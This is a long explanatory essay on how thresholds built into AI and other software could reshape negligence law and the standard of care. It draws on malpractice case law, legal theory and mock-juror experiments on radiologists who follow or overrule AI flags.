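# How norms encoded in deployed AI systems feed back into human law and moral standards

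## What it means for a machine's rule to enter human law

Software now advises many of the people whose work courts later judge. A radiologist, for example, might read a brain scan as normal even though the software had flagged a possible bleed. If the patient suffers lasting brain damage and sues, a jury must decide what a careful doctor would have done.

Researchers have put cases like this one to mock jurors, but real courts have so far set few precedents, as Bettelheim reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). The question extends beyond radiology, because programs that score borrowers, filter uploads and answer moral questions also carry encoded norms. An encoded norm is a rule or threshold for acceptable conduct that developers build into a system, or that the system learns from data, and that it applies whenever it runs. Feedback occurs when an encoded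 norm, once in use, changes the legal or moral standard that people have to meet. Most of the long-run evidence on feedback predates current AI. It concerns credit scores, other statistical formulas and software that follows hand-written rules, and it is uncertain how far this evidence applies to current models.

### Reasonable care, custom and safe harbours

Negligence is legal fault for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, even without bad intent. A judge or jury compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person, an imagined careful person in the same circumstances, would have done. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) distinguishes the reasonable person from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving, which the reasonable person would not do. The standard of care is the level of care the law requires of a person or profession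 in given circumstances, so a radiologist must meet a higher one than a passer-by who glances at the same scan.

Lawyers distinguish rules from open-ended standards. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a shop's duty to deal with spills on its floor, which is a standard. The law sets no three-minute deadline and requires only reasonable care under the circumstances. Most software needs something closer to a rule. A program that reads medical scans must flag them at some level of suspicion, and whoever chose that level has decided, in practice, how much suspicion deserves a second look. If courts later expect doctors to act on the flag, the developer's threshold partly defines a standard that the law had left open. The distinction is less clear for language models, because they can take circumstances into account, but a model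 that gives millions of users much the same answer still works a good deal like a rule.

Custom is what most members of a trade or profession do. Courts may treat it as evidence of reasonable care, and it has carried unusual weight in American medicine, because a doctor who followed customary practice traditionally met the legal standard. That is changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" of case law many US courts follow, finalised a restatement on medical malpractice. Its "reasonable physician" standard takes account of customary practice but is not bound by it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* notes that the restatement sometimes allows juries to override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards.

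A safe harbour is a rule that makes conduct lawful, or presumes it lawful, if it meets set conditions. A legislature might tell courts to presume that a lender acted responsibly if its software passed a stated test. A safe harbour gives its condition legal force on the day the law takes effect, whereas custom takes years to form and a jury may still disregard it. It also encourages people to meet the condition, since anyone who does is protected and everyone else has to argue that their conduct was lawful.

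### The tugboats and the radio sets

The best-known American decision on custom and new technology concerns two tugboats, the T. J. Hooper and the Montrose. In March 1928 each left Virginia heading north with three coal barges in tow. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a harbour of refuge, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and each tug lost a barge. A government station at Arlington had broadcast forecasts of rising easterly winds, and four other tugs with similar tows had already taken shelter at the breakwater. The Hooper's radio was practically useless and the Montrose's was a home-made set in poor order, so neither crew heard the forecasts. No statute required such tugs to carry a receiver, so the claim against them depended on whether reasonable care required one.

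The trial judge, Coxe, held that it did, relying on custom. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, he found that the use of radios was almost universal, after one master testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried them. The appeal court reached the same result without relying on custom. Hand (1932) wrote in *The Tj Hooper* that there was no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, because only one company did so. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because many of the sets in use belonged to the masters personally, and owners did not generally supply them. The case is sometimes retold as one about a trade without radios, which the trial record contradicts.

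In the appeal decision, Hand found that a suitable receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to the barges. He later turned this weighing of cost against risk into a formula. He accepted in the decision that common practice is usually prudent, but held that it never settles the matter, since a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. A court may therefore require a technology that most of a trade has not adopted, or find that one everybody uses is not enough.

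Later courts have applied the principle widely. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State case, among these decisions. Eye doctors there did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and the court held that they should have.

The analogy with AI is limited because software that flags a scan does more than a radio did. A radio gave the master a forecast and left the decision about the harbour to him. The software applies its own threshold and in effect recommends a second look. A court could hold that a careful radiologist must have such software available, or that she must act on what it flags. Only the second holding would make the software's threshold part of the standard of care. Under present law, the human user is answerable in either case. Selbst (2020) observes in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that a doctor is legally expected to understand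 her tools well enough to meet her duty of care while using them.

### From software to standard in four steps

A machine's rule can enter human law or morality by the following route.

1. Encoding: a developer, a client or a training process fixes a norm in a system, such as the level of suspicion at which a scan gets a flag.
2. Spread: hospitals, lenders, platforms or members of the public take up the system and adjust their conduct to it.
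3. Expectation: colleagues, customers and potential jurors come to expect that conduct, and a person who departs from it has some explaining to do.
4. Adoption: a court, a regulator or the public treats the expectation as the standard, and applies it even to people who never used the system.

The process can stall at any of these points. Software may spread for years without anyone thinking worse of those who ignore it, or a court may recognise an expectation but decline to enforce it.

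Legal scholarship described a loop like this before machine learning was in wide use. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008) gives the example of a doctor who is nearly certain that a swollen lymph node is only infected, but orders an ultrasound because she fears a lawsuit. If enough colleagues do the same, the ultrasound becomes common practice, and the law, which relies on common practice, begins to require it. A doctor who still wants a margin of safety then has to add a biopsy, and the cycle can repeat.

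Two conditions must hold for this to happen, and Gibson illustrates both with speed limits. First, the law must depend on what people do. A fixed limit of 55 miles per hour stays at 55 even if everyone drives at 70, but a limit that officials recalculated from the past day's average traffic speed would gradually rise. A duty to drive at a "safe" speed falls in between, because it depends on accident studies as well as habit. Second, what people do must differ from what the law already requires. If all drivers keep exactly to the posted speed, even the self-adjusting limit never changes.

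An encoded norm that repeats an existing duty therefore changes nothing, while a stricter one can raise the standard and a laxer one can lower it. In medicine the pressure is mostly to raise it, because doctors risk little by ordering an extra scan and may lose a great deal in a lawsuit. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the radiology experiments, told Bettelheim that he was concerned about doctors ordering follow-up scans defensively. Expectations of reasonable conduct do not form automatically, however. Selbst argues that they catch up with most technologies as people grow familiar with them, but doubts that this will happen with AI unless legislators force more openness about how it fails.

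### Developments that look like feedback

Much of the law about AI has nothing to do with feedback. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a shield would settle who pays for a machine's errors without taking a standard of conduct from the machine. If the statute protected only clinicians who had followed the software's advice, it would involve feedback, because the law would then be rewarding obedience to the encoded norm.

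Influence can also run from people to machines. Rane wants developers to train and test AI systems against the reasonable person standard, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses systems that comply with human law and reason in ways lawyers accept. Both proposals adapt the machine to the human standard and leave that standard unchanged. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found, over nearly 10,000 simulated judgments, that language models reproduce the patterns in lay people's judgments of what is reasonable. This similarity is not evidence that the human standard has changed, but it could start a feedback loop. The same study warns that training data freeze social norms at one moment, so a court that relied on such a model might keep applying a standard the public had since abandoned.

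New scientific evidence is harder to tell apart from feedback, because it can change software and law at the same time. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes research in which radiologists working with an AI algorithm detected more brain aneurysms. If courts come to expect radiologists to use such a tool, the reason may be that the research persuaded both doctors and judges. In that case, the evidence changed the law and would have done so no matter how many hospitals had bought the product.

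An older machine, the electronic fetal monitor, became standard in US births despite unfavourable trial results. It records a baby's heartbeat continuously during labour, in place of a nurse or doctor listening at intervals. By Gibson's account, US hospitals had about 1,000 monitors in 1972, and four years later 99 per cent of teaching hospitals had one. The first randomised trial, in 1976, found no better outcomes for patients. Almost all later trials also found no benefit except fewer newborn seizures, and they found more caesarean deliveries. Use of the monitors rose to 62 per cent of births in 1988 and 85 per cent in 2002. An Oklahoma jury made what was then the state's largest malpractice award against a doctor who had not used a monitor at a birth in 1978, and in 1987 a public health review called monitoring the generally accepted standard of care.

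### What would show that feedback has happened

The simplest test is whether the encoded norm was in wide use before the legal or moral standard changed. If the law changed first, the software only followed it. Fetal monitoring passes this test, but Gibson concedes that correlation is not causation, and that marketing, admiring press coverage and doctors' sincere belief in the device all helped it spread. The monitor also had no built-in threshold for intervening, since obstetricians read the tracings themselves. The use of a machine entered the standard of care, which is weaker than the adoption of a machine's rule.

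A comparison group helps rule out other causes. If two states, professions or groups of jurors are alike except that one has the software, and only that one changes its standard, a general trend towards caution is unlikely to explain the change. Gibson's figures on the spread of fetal monitors are national, so they do not allow such a comparison.

The most direct evidence is a judgment, regulation or professional guideline that adopts the machine's rule, preferably citing its source. Arbitrary cut-offs are especially useful evidence because two bodies are unlikely to choose the same one independently, whereas they might both decide that doctors should be careful. A text can also be evidence against feedback, as when a court considers a widely used tool and declines to treat its output as the standard of care.

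Different kinds of research cover different parts of the process. Theoretical work explains why one step should lead to the next but provides no observations of any step. Experiments with mock jurors have the cleanest comparison groups, because the researcher randomly assigns who hears about the software. However, they measure expectations, and their verdicts have no legal force. Court decisions record the words in which judges adopt or reject a standard, but they are a small and unusual sample, since few disputes lead to a lawsuit and fewer still reach judgment. Regulatory records in medicine, credit and compliance cover enough time to trace a rule from software into law, with dates and documents, but they usually lack a comparison group without the software.

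Field studies that compare officials' decisions with and without a score can show that a tool changed what people do, but not that it changed a standard. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cautions that the carryover of behaviour from dealings with machines does not by itself establish that an institution has adopted it. A judge who detains more defendants after receiving a risk score has changed a practice, but the wording of the law on detention may stay the same. Changes in moral standards are even harder to document because no court judgment records them, so researchers have to rely on repeated surveys and on comparisons between people who have and have not used a system.

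## Theories of why the law should follow machines, and why it may not

Theories of feedback in negligence law start from the idea that a careful person would use a machine that does a job better than people can. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) applied this idea to medical diagnosis in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*. They concluded that malpractice law would require doctors to use the better machine, and that this apparently sensible response could eventually make diagnosis worse.

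### The argument that better machines become compulsory

The argument rests on two assumptions about the future. The first is that a machine-learning system, meaning software that learns patterns from examples, will prove measurably better than doctors at some specialised kind of diagnosis. "Better" here means that, to a statistically significant degree, the system misses fewer cases without raising more false alarms, raises fewer false alarms without missing more cases, or improves on both. The second is that the specialty is practised away from the patient, as radiology is, so that a treating doctor is still there to act on the result. The argument then has four premises.

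1. Malpractice law requires doctors to use a diagnostic method once it is demonstrably better and affordable.
2. Diagnostic software will meet that description, and hospitals can adopt it more easily than most medical technology.
3. Overruling a more accurate machine is legally dangerous, so doctors will defer to it and hospitals will employ fewer specialists.
4. As specialists disappear, so will the skill and the fresh data that people need to check and retrain the machine.

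American courts have sometimes moved as fast as the first premise suggests. In 1910 a Washington court declined to treat the lack of an X-ray as conclusive proof of negligence, because witnesses said doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to establish a case against a doctor. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. Where following custom still protects doctors from liability, Froomkin and colleagues expect a duty to use the software to arise later, once most specialists use it. Most of their examples are technologies that worked, though they acknowledge fetal monitoring as an exception.

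The second premise depends on how hospitals would buy the software. An early MRI scanner cost about $2 million, plus $1 million to install, but hospitals could spread the cost over many patients, so failing to use one became malpractice in many cases. Diagnostic software needs no such machine on site, because any clinic that can digitise a scan can send it to a computer elsewhere.

Legal risk pushes doctors to defer to the machine. A doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong must explain why she rejected the more reliable opinion. If she follows it, she has met the professional standard even if the patient is harmed. At first, doctor and machine together may do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. Once the machine alone does as well as the pair, the doctor looks like an avoidable expense. The paper predicts that hospitals will give each remaining specialist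 more cases to review, until the review becomes little more than a check for obvious blunders.

The loss of data is easiest to see when equipment changes. A radiologist who can recognise a tumour on an old scan can probably recognise it on a sharper one. Software, however, needs a new set of examples labelled by experts, because the sharper image is a new kind of data. An old system can sometimes label examples for its successor, as when a clinic photographs the same patch of skin with two cameras. But scanning large numbers of patients twice with CT would expose them to extra radiation. The problem grows if software also chooses the treatment. If it always recommends a certain drug for a certain cancer, nobody will learn whether radiotherapy would have worked better.

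Froomkin and colleagues argue that nobody could be confident that accuracy would stay high or keep improving, though they do not claim that it must fall. They call this the most speculative part of their argument. Early evidence on recruitment was mixed. Many students in a survey of 17 Canadian medical schools said that fear of AI put them off radiology, but in the United States the share of residency applicants applying to diagnostic radiology in 2017–18 was the highest since 2010.

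Their remedy is to define the standard of care as the machine plus meaningful review by a doctor, even after the machine does better alone. They considered exempting doctors who do not use the software, but that would weaken a useful incentive and would not stop insurers from replacing doctors to save money. They also considered protecting doctors who overrule the machine unless they are grossly negligent, but that might encourage too many bad overrides. Under their preferred rule, a doctor who overrules the machine must still show that the decision was appropriate. They concede that the rule would be expensive and might not supply enough new data, because the software learns only from correct overrides, and there are fewer opportunities for these as it becomes more accurate.

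### Weighing the cost of care

Even a superior tool may cost too much to be compulsory. American lawyers often analyse this question with the Hand formula, named after the judge in the T. J. Hooper appeal and usually traced to his opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L):

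B < P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool prevents one missed brain bleed in every 10,000 scans, and that each missed bleed causes a loss of $1,000,000. The expected saving is $100 a scan. The software costs $20 a scan. It also raises false alarms on 4.5% of scans, and doctors spend $1,000 ruling out each one, which adds $45 a scan. The total burden of $65 is less than the saving, so reasonable care requires the tool. If the tool raised false alarms on 10% of scans and caught no more bleeds, the burden would be $120, and a hospital could refuse it without being negligent.

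The threshold a developer chooses affects both how many bleeds the tool catches and how many false alarms it raises, so it can change the legal answer. The formula does not include the number of hospitals that already own the tool, so a court that applied the formula strictly could decline to require an expensive tool even if every hospital had bought it.

### Judging people against computers

Even if the law required people to use a machine, it would still judge their conduct against that of a reasonable person. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, proposed changing that standard. In American law, a person who causes an accident is usually liable only for negligence, but the supplier of a machine that causes the same accident is likely to face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Abbott argued that this difference discourages automation even where it would save lives.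 He would apply negligence to an autonomous machine's conduct too, if its supplier can show that the machine is safer than a reasonable person.

Once computers are safer than people and practical to substitute for them, he would then have courts compare human defendants with what a computer would have done in their place. A driver who braked as fast as humanly possible would still be liable if a computer would have stopped in time. People could still drive, but at their own legal risk. As computers improved, human drivers would become almost strictly liable for the harm they caused.

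Abbott considers his rule consistent with existing law, which already makes no allowance for people who are naturally clumsy. The analogy is imperfect, because a clumsy driver falls short of what most people can manage, whereas under Abbott's rule everyone would eventually fall short. The rule is easier to defend as a way of making human drivers pay for the extra accidents they cause than as a judgment that they did something wrong. Abbott's later book, *The Reasonable Robot*, generalises the idea into "AI legal neutrality", the principle that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. He presents it as a default that lawmakers may depart from for good reasons, such as transparency or accountability.

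His main example was driverless cars. He cited figures showing that 94% of crashes involve human error and that more than 37,000 people a year die on American roads. The first figure doesn't show how many crashes automation would prevent, because computers also make errors.

Legislation on driverless cars has so far used human drivers as the standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This resembles the first half of Abbott's proposal, in which a machine's performance is measured against a person's. The Act does not take the further step of holding human drivers to the performance of automated vehicles. Even so, if careful drivers come to rely on automatic braking, courts may expect more of human drivers, which would also raise the standard for automated vehicles.

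### Errors that users cannot foresee

Selbst argues that someone who has adopted an AI tool may still be unable to judge its suggestions. When AI imitates a human ability, such as recognising a bus or a pedestrian, anyone watching can see when it fails. But tools that assist decisions often look for patterns that people cannot detect. If such a tool suggests a rare disease that a doctor had not considered, she may have no principled basis for accepting or rejecting the suggestion. The correct diagnosis usually emerges later, though perhaps only because the patient has been injured. With a personalised treatment, the truth may never emerge, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on a different drug.

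Liability for negligence requires that more care would have prevented the harm. If no amount of care would have exposed the machine's error, a court can judge only whether the decision to use the machine was reasonable. If it was, the injured patient loses, since holding the doctor liable anyway would amount to strict liability. AI could therefore reduce injuries while leaving the remaining victims without compensation. This problem also weakens the remedy Froomkin and colleagues propose, because a doctor's review is meaningful only if she can recognise at least some of the machine's mistakes.

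Explanations make some mistakes visible. Selbst describes a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, probably because these patients noticed symptoms early and received emergency treatment. The researchers had built the model so that they could inspect the relationships it relied on, and they saw that this one made no medical sense. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link. Experience can also help. Staff in the Duke hospital system developed new intuitions about software for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as they worked with it.

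Selbst doubts that such experience will build up fast enough to settle a standard of care, because companies keep their systems secret, the systems behave differently in different settings, and developers change them rapidly. A court could still require hospitals to have the software. Doctors could then have a duty to use a tool but no settled standard for when to reject its output, so in many cases they would follow the tool's threshold by default.

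### Why accuracy alone may create no duty

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, rejects the inference that AI's superior accuracy creates a legal duty. She considers English law, where the 1957 *Bolam* case established that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Forty years later, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that the opinion must have a logical basis.

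According to Berz, a tool's average accuracy leaves two important risks unknown. The tool may be wrong about a particular patient, who may be unlike the people in its training data. It may also do worse than the particular doctor, since a tool that beats the average radiologist may not beat an excellent one. The second risk is little help to an ordinary radiologist's case because, as Berz herself explains, the law holds professionals to an objective standard, not to their personal ability.

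She also questions whether a court could apply the Hand formula, which in England is an aid to reasoning and not a legal test, because it needs inputs that somebody can estimate. In the earlier example, suppose that the tool's opacity leaves experts unsure whether it averts one missed bleed in 20,000 scans or one in 5,000. The benefit could then be anywhere from $50 to $200 a scan, so a court could not tell whether it exceeds the $65 burden. Even a reliable average might not show that the tool makes diagnosis worse for some patients, such as those with rare conditions.

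Berz would recognise a duty to use a tool only if it met three conditions:

- Regulators have approved the tool for sale and use.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes guidance for the health service in England, has endorsed it.
- Clinicians have enough information about its purpose, data and limitations to judge when it is suitable.

A doctor would have a duty to follow a particular result only if she also had an explanation of it that made clinical sense. Once a tool meets the conditions for use, the burden of justification shifts to the doctor who doesn't use it. A patient's refusal or a case outside the tool's intended scope would be a good reason, but general unease would not.

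In this theory of controlled feedback, an institution examines the encoded norm before the law gives it weight. Froomkin and colleagues instead expect courts to act on evidence that a machine performs better, without waiting for an endorsement. English law leaves some room for this. Berz notes that judges applying *Bolitho* have been willing to scrutinise a failure to use available diagnostic technology where a small risk of serious harm made the failure indefensible. She also expects custom to replace formal endorsement as a tool becomes established.

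Research she cites suggests that it may be too early to choose between doctor and machine. In a 2025 study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than groups made up of either alone. The cases were realistic written descriptions, so the result may not carry over fully to hospital practice. If it does, ordinary malpractice law should favour the combination without a special rule to protect the human role.

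### How a standard could drift

A machine's performance could become part of the standard of care through custom, without any court or agency deciding that it should. This resembles the process described by the theory of legal endogeneity, in which courts come to treat organisations' own compliance practices as what the law requires. A small numerical model with invented numbers illustrates how this might work. It simplifies the law, since courts judge a doctor's care rather than her detection rate.

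Doctors detect 80% of bleeds unaided and 90% with a tool. The detection rate that courts expect starts at 80% and moves halfway towards doctors' current average in each period. In the first period, 20% of doctors use the tool, so the average is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%, and the expected rate rises to 81%. The right-hand columns show what happens if fear of lawsuits makes doctors adopt the tool sooner.

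| Period | Doctors using the tool | Average detection | Expected rate | Use with legal pressure | Expected rate with legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 80% | – | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 82% | 81% | 20% | 81% |
| 2 | 50% | 85% | 83% | 60% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 88% | 85.5% | 100% | 86.75% |

Doctors without the tool are as good in the third period as they were at the start, but they now fall 5.5 percentage points short of what courts expect. In the model, legal pressure widens this gap faster but does not change the limit of the drift, which stays at 90% as long as the tool performs at that level. Froomkin and colleagues cite some evidence of such pressure, from studies of American states that replaced custom-based standards with a national standard of reasonable care. Doctors' adoption of innovations in those states moved towards the national average, which suggests that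 they were responding to the law.

The drift stops if adoption stops, which could happen if the tool has high costs or many false alarms. If use stays at 20%, average detection stays at 82% and the expected rate never exceeds that. A court can also refuse to treat common use as evidence of what care requires, which keeps the expected rate at 80% however many doctors buy the tool. Under Berz's approach, it would stay there until the tool met her conditions. Froomkin and colleagues instead propose a remedy that lets the expected rate rise but prevents the machine alone from becoming the standard.

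The same mechanism can lower a standard. Suppose every doctor has adopted the tool by the fourth period, and hospitals then install new scanners on which the tool detects only 84% of bleeds. The expected rate would fall from 85.5% to 84.75%, and doctors who relied on the less accurate tool would soon meet the standard again. To notice the decline, hospitals would have to check the tool against independent readings by experts, whom Froomkin and colleagues expect to become scarce.

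## Experiments on how AI advice and AI models affect judgments of reasonable care

The numerical model of drift was based on the assumption that courts expect more of doctors as better software spreads. In American malpractice trials, jurors often decide what to expect of a doctor, so researchers have described hypothetical lawsuits to members of the public and asked them to judge the doctor.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

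The earliest of these experiments dates from March 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor's treatment of a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital routinely uses Oncology-AI, a program that recommends doses of a chemotherapy drug and has the necessary regulatory approvals. Some participants read that it recommended the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks, others that it recommended 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, so a low score points towards liability.

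Some legal scholars had thought that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who follows unusual advice from a machine takes a legal risk. Others, including Froomkin and colleagues, expected doctors who overrule the machine to come to face greater legal risk. Tobia and colleagues analysed 1,356 responses and found that participants gave weight both to whether the care was standard and to whether the doctor followed the machine's advice.

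Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings.

| Dose the doctor gave | Software's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
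|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, both the standard and the nonstandard dose scored 1.22 points higher when the software had recommended them than when the doctor overruled it. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one added only 0.68 points. A doctor who received nonstandard advice therefore gained no protection by giving the standard dose, because overruling the software lowered the score more than standard care raised it.

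Participants also rated whether most physicians would have made the same choice, and those answers followed the same pattern. Tobia and colleagues therefore predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the software became more common. The American results from 2023 do not support this prediction. The software's support was then worth 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier value, although AI had become far more familiar. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern survived, but this is true only of its direction. The second survey worded the question slightly differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion. Still, these are the only two measurements of the same expectation at different dates, and they do not show it rising.

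The German doctors were more lenient than either public sample. They also rated the unusual dose as highly as the standard one when the software had recommended it. The German public gave the software less weight, especially when it recommended the unusual dose. If court-appointed experts think like the doctors in this sample, software could influence German malpractice law even without public support. However, all the doctors worked at academic hospitals, and few may have had the forensic experience that court experts usually have.

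Neither experiment included a doctor without the software, so the ratings cannot show whether accepting the advice protected doctors or rejecting it harmed them. The design also linked the doctor's choice to the software's accuracy. Because every patient came to harm, the advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it.

### Missed diagnoses

In radiology experiments published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 652 American adults about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed lung cancer. The experiments included a group without AI. Cheng and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* that each participant answered one yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with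 the patient.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. Two of these disclosed an error rate. The false omission rate is the share of scans the software calls clear that in fact contain an abnormality, and the researchers set it at 1%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that are in fact normal, and they set it at 50%. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the share who sided with the patient in each version, in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

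| Version of the case | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with the 1% error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with the 50% error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI flag raised the share siding with the patient by 16.6 percentage points in the bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case, compared with no AI. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist lowered the share by only 6.3 and 1.7 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. At least in radiology, overruling an AI that is right seems to hurt a doctor's case more than agreeing with one that is wrong helps it, a question the chemotherapy experiments left open.

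Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. That would explain the effect of the flag, but it fits poorly with the results when the software and the radiologist both missed the bleed. Someone who believed the software was nearly perfect should conclude that a bleed it missed was almost impossible to see, and should excuse the radiologist. Hindsight may explain the asymmetry better, because participants knew the bleed was there. They could infer from a correct flag that the bleed was detectable and that the radiologist had been warned. When both missed it, participants learned only that the software had failed too, which could mean that the scan was difficult or that both readings were poor.

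The effect of the error rates also has more than one explanation. The researchers suggest that a reminder of the machine's fallibility makes jurors more forgiving of human mistakes. But the two figures excuse the radiologist for different reasons. A false discovery rate of 50% means that half of the software's flags are wrong, so a careful radiologist has good reason to overrule some of them. A false omission rate of 1% makes the software look reliable when it calls a scan clear, so agreeing with it seems sensible. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects participants responded to.

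Disclosing error rates also worked much better in the bleed case than in the cancer case, where it moved opinion by 5.6 points after a flag and 7.1 after a shared mistake. With about 136 people in each group, differences this small can easily arise by chance. A defence lawyer could not count on disclosure to cancel the effect of a flag.

A radiologist's safest response to this asymmetry is to act on every flag. If half the flags are false alarms, half the follow-up tests will find nothing. Co-author Grayson Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that a radiologist who disagrees with AI and is wrong will have it used against her, and that the result is anxiety and extra tests for patients and higher costs for everyone who pays for healthcare. This is the defensive behaviour that Gibson described in the lymph node example,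 except that a threshold set by a software developer now determines which patients get the extra test.

### Reading the scan twice

The same team tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. Their study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, had 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it first without AI and then again with the flag in view, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants sided with the patient more often in the single-reading version (106 of 142, or 74.7%) than in the double-reading version (74 of 140, or 52.9%).

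Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, compares the second figure with 56.3% for a case in which the radiologist used no AI. The 56.3% matches the group without AI in the 2025 bleed experiment, which used the same invented case. It does not come from this experiment, whose preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes only two groups in its abstract, both with AI. The comparison makes it look as though a second reading removes the entire penalty for overruling the AI. That may be true, but the two figures come from separate samples, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants between them. The gap between one reading and two is much firmer evidence because it comes from a randomised comparison.

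The reason for the gap is less clear. Carey suggests that the single reading looked like passive deference to the machine, but the radiologist in that version had overruled it. Participants may have given credit for extra effort, or trusted an opinion that the radiologist formed before the software could influence it. The double reading changed both the number of readings and their order, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also does not show whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

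Some practices already work in a similar order for other reasons. Virtual Radiologic, which reads scans remotely, runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the two disagree, a second radiologist reviews the case and may send it back for another look. Ben Strong, the company's chief medical officer, told Carey that it does this to avoid biasing the first reading. If other practices adopt double reading to look better in front of a jury, it could become customary. A radiologist who read each scan once would have to justify doing less than her colleagues, so the software would have raised the standard of care even for scans it flagged wrongly.

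### What the vignettes leave out

Participants in these experiments answered alone after reading a short description. Real jurors hear evidence for days and then argue about it, so individual opinions do not translate directly into verdicts. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from people who thought like the single-reading group in the double-reading study, and they voted before any discussion, at least seven would side with the patient about 94% of the time. For jurors who thought like the double-reading group, the figure would be about 47%. Discussion might then widen the difference or reverse it.

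Expert testimony could matter even more. In a real trial, one expert might say that a competent radiologist would have acted on the flag, and another might explain how often such flags are wrong. Tobia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether jurors would favour the expert who supports the AI. A single error rate had a large effect in the bleed case, which suggests that such testimony could change the outcome.

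Judges also instruct jurors on the law. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants in the double-reading study were told that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists". That wording defines reasonable care by customary practice, and the experiment did not compare it with an instruction based on the newer "reasonable physician" standard.

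The experiments are also limited because every invented patient comes to harm. A doctor's legal risk depends on both how often a decision causes harm and how often jurors would blame her for that harm. Suppose following the software would harm 4 patients in 100, and jurors would blame the doctor in half of those cases. Overruling it would harm 1 in 100, but jurors would blame her three-quarters of the time. She would be liable for 2 patients in 100 if she followed the advice and 0.75 in 100 if she overruled it. A confident doctor may therefore have good legal reason to reject the software's advice, even though jurors judge each rejection more harshly.

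Most malpractice claims settle, so juries decide only a small fraction of them. The experiments may still influence settlements, because lawyers settle based on what they think a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the double-reading study, told Penn State that hospitals could use such findings to decide whether to buy a product, how doctors should work with it and whether to settle. Expectations measured in an experiment could therefore shape medical practice before any court endorses them.

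### Why common practice matters to jurors

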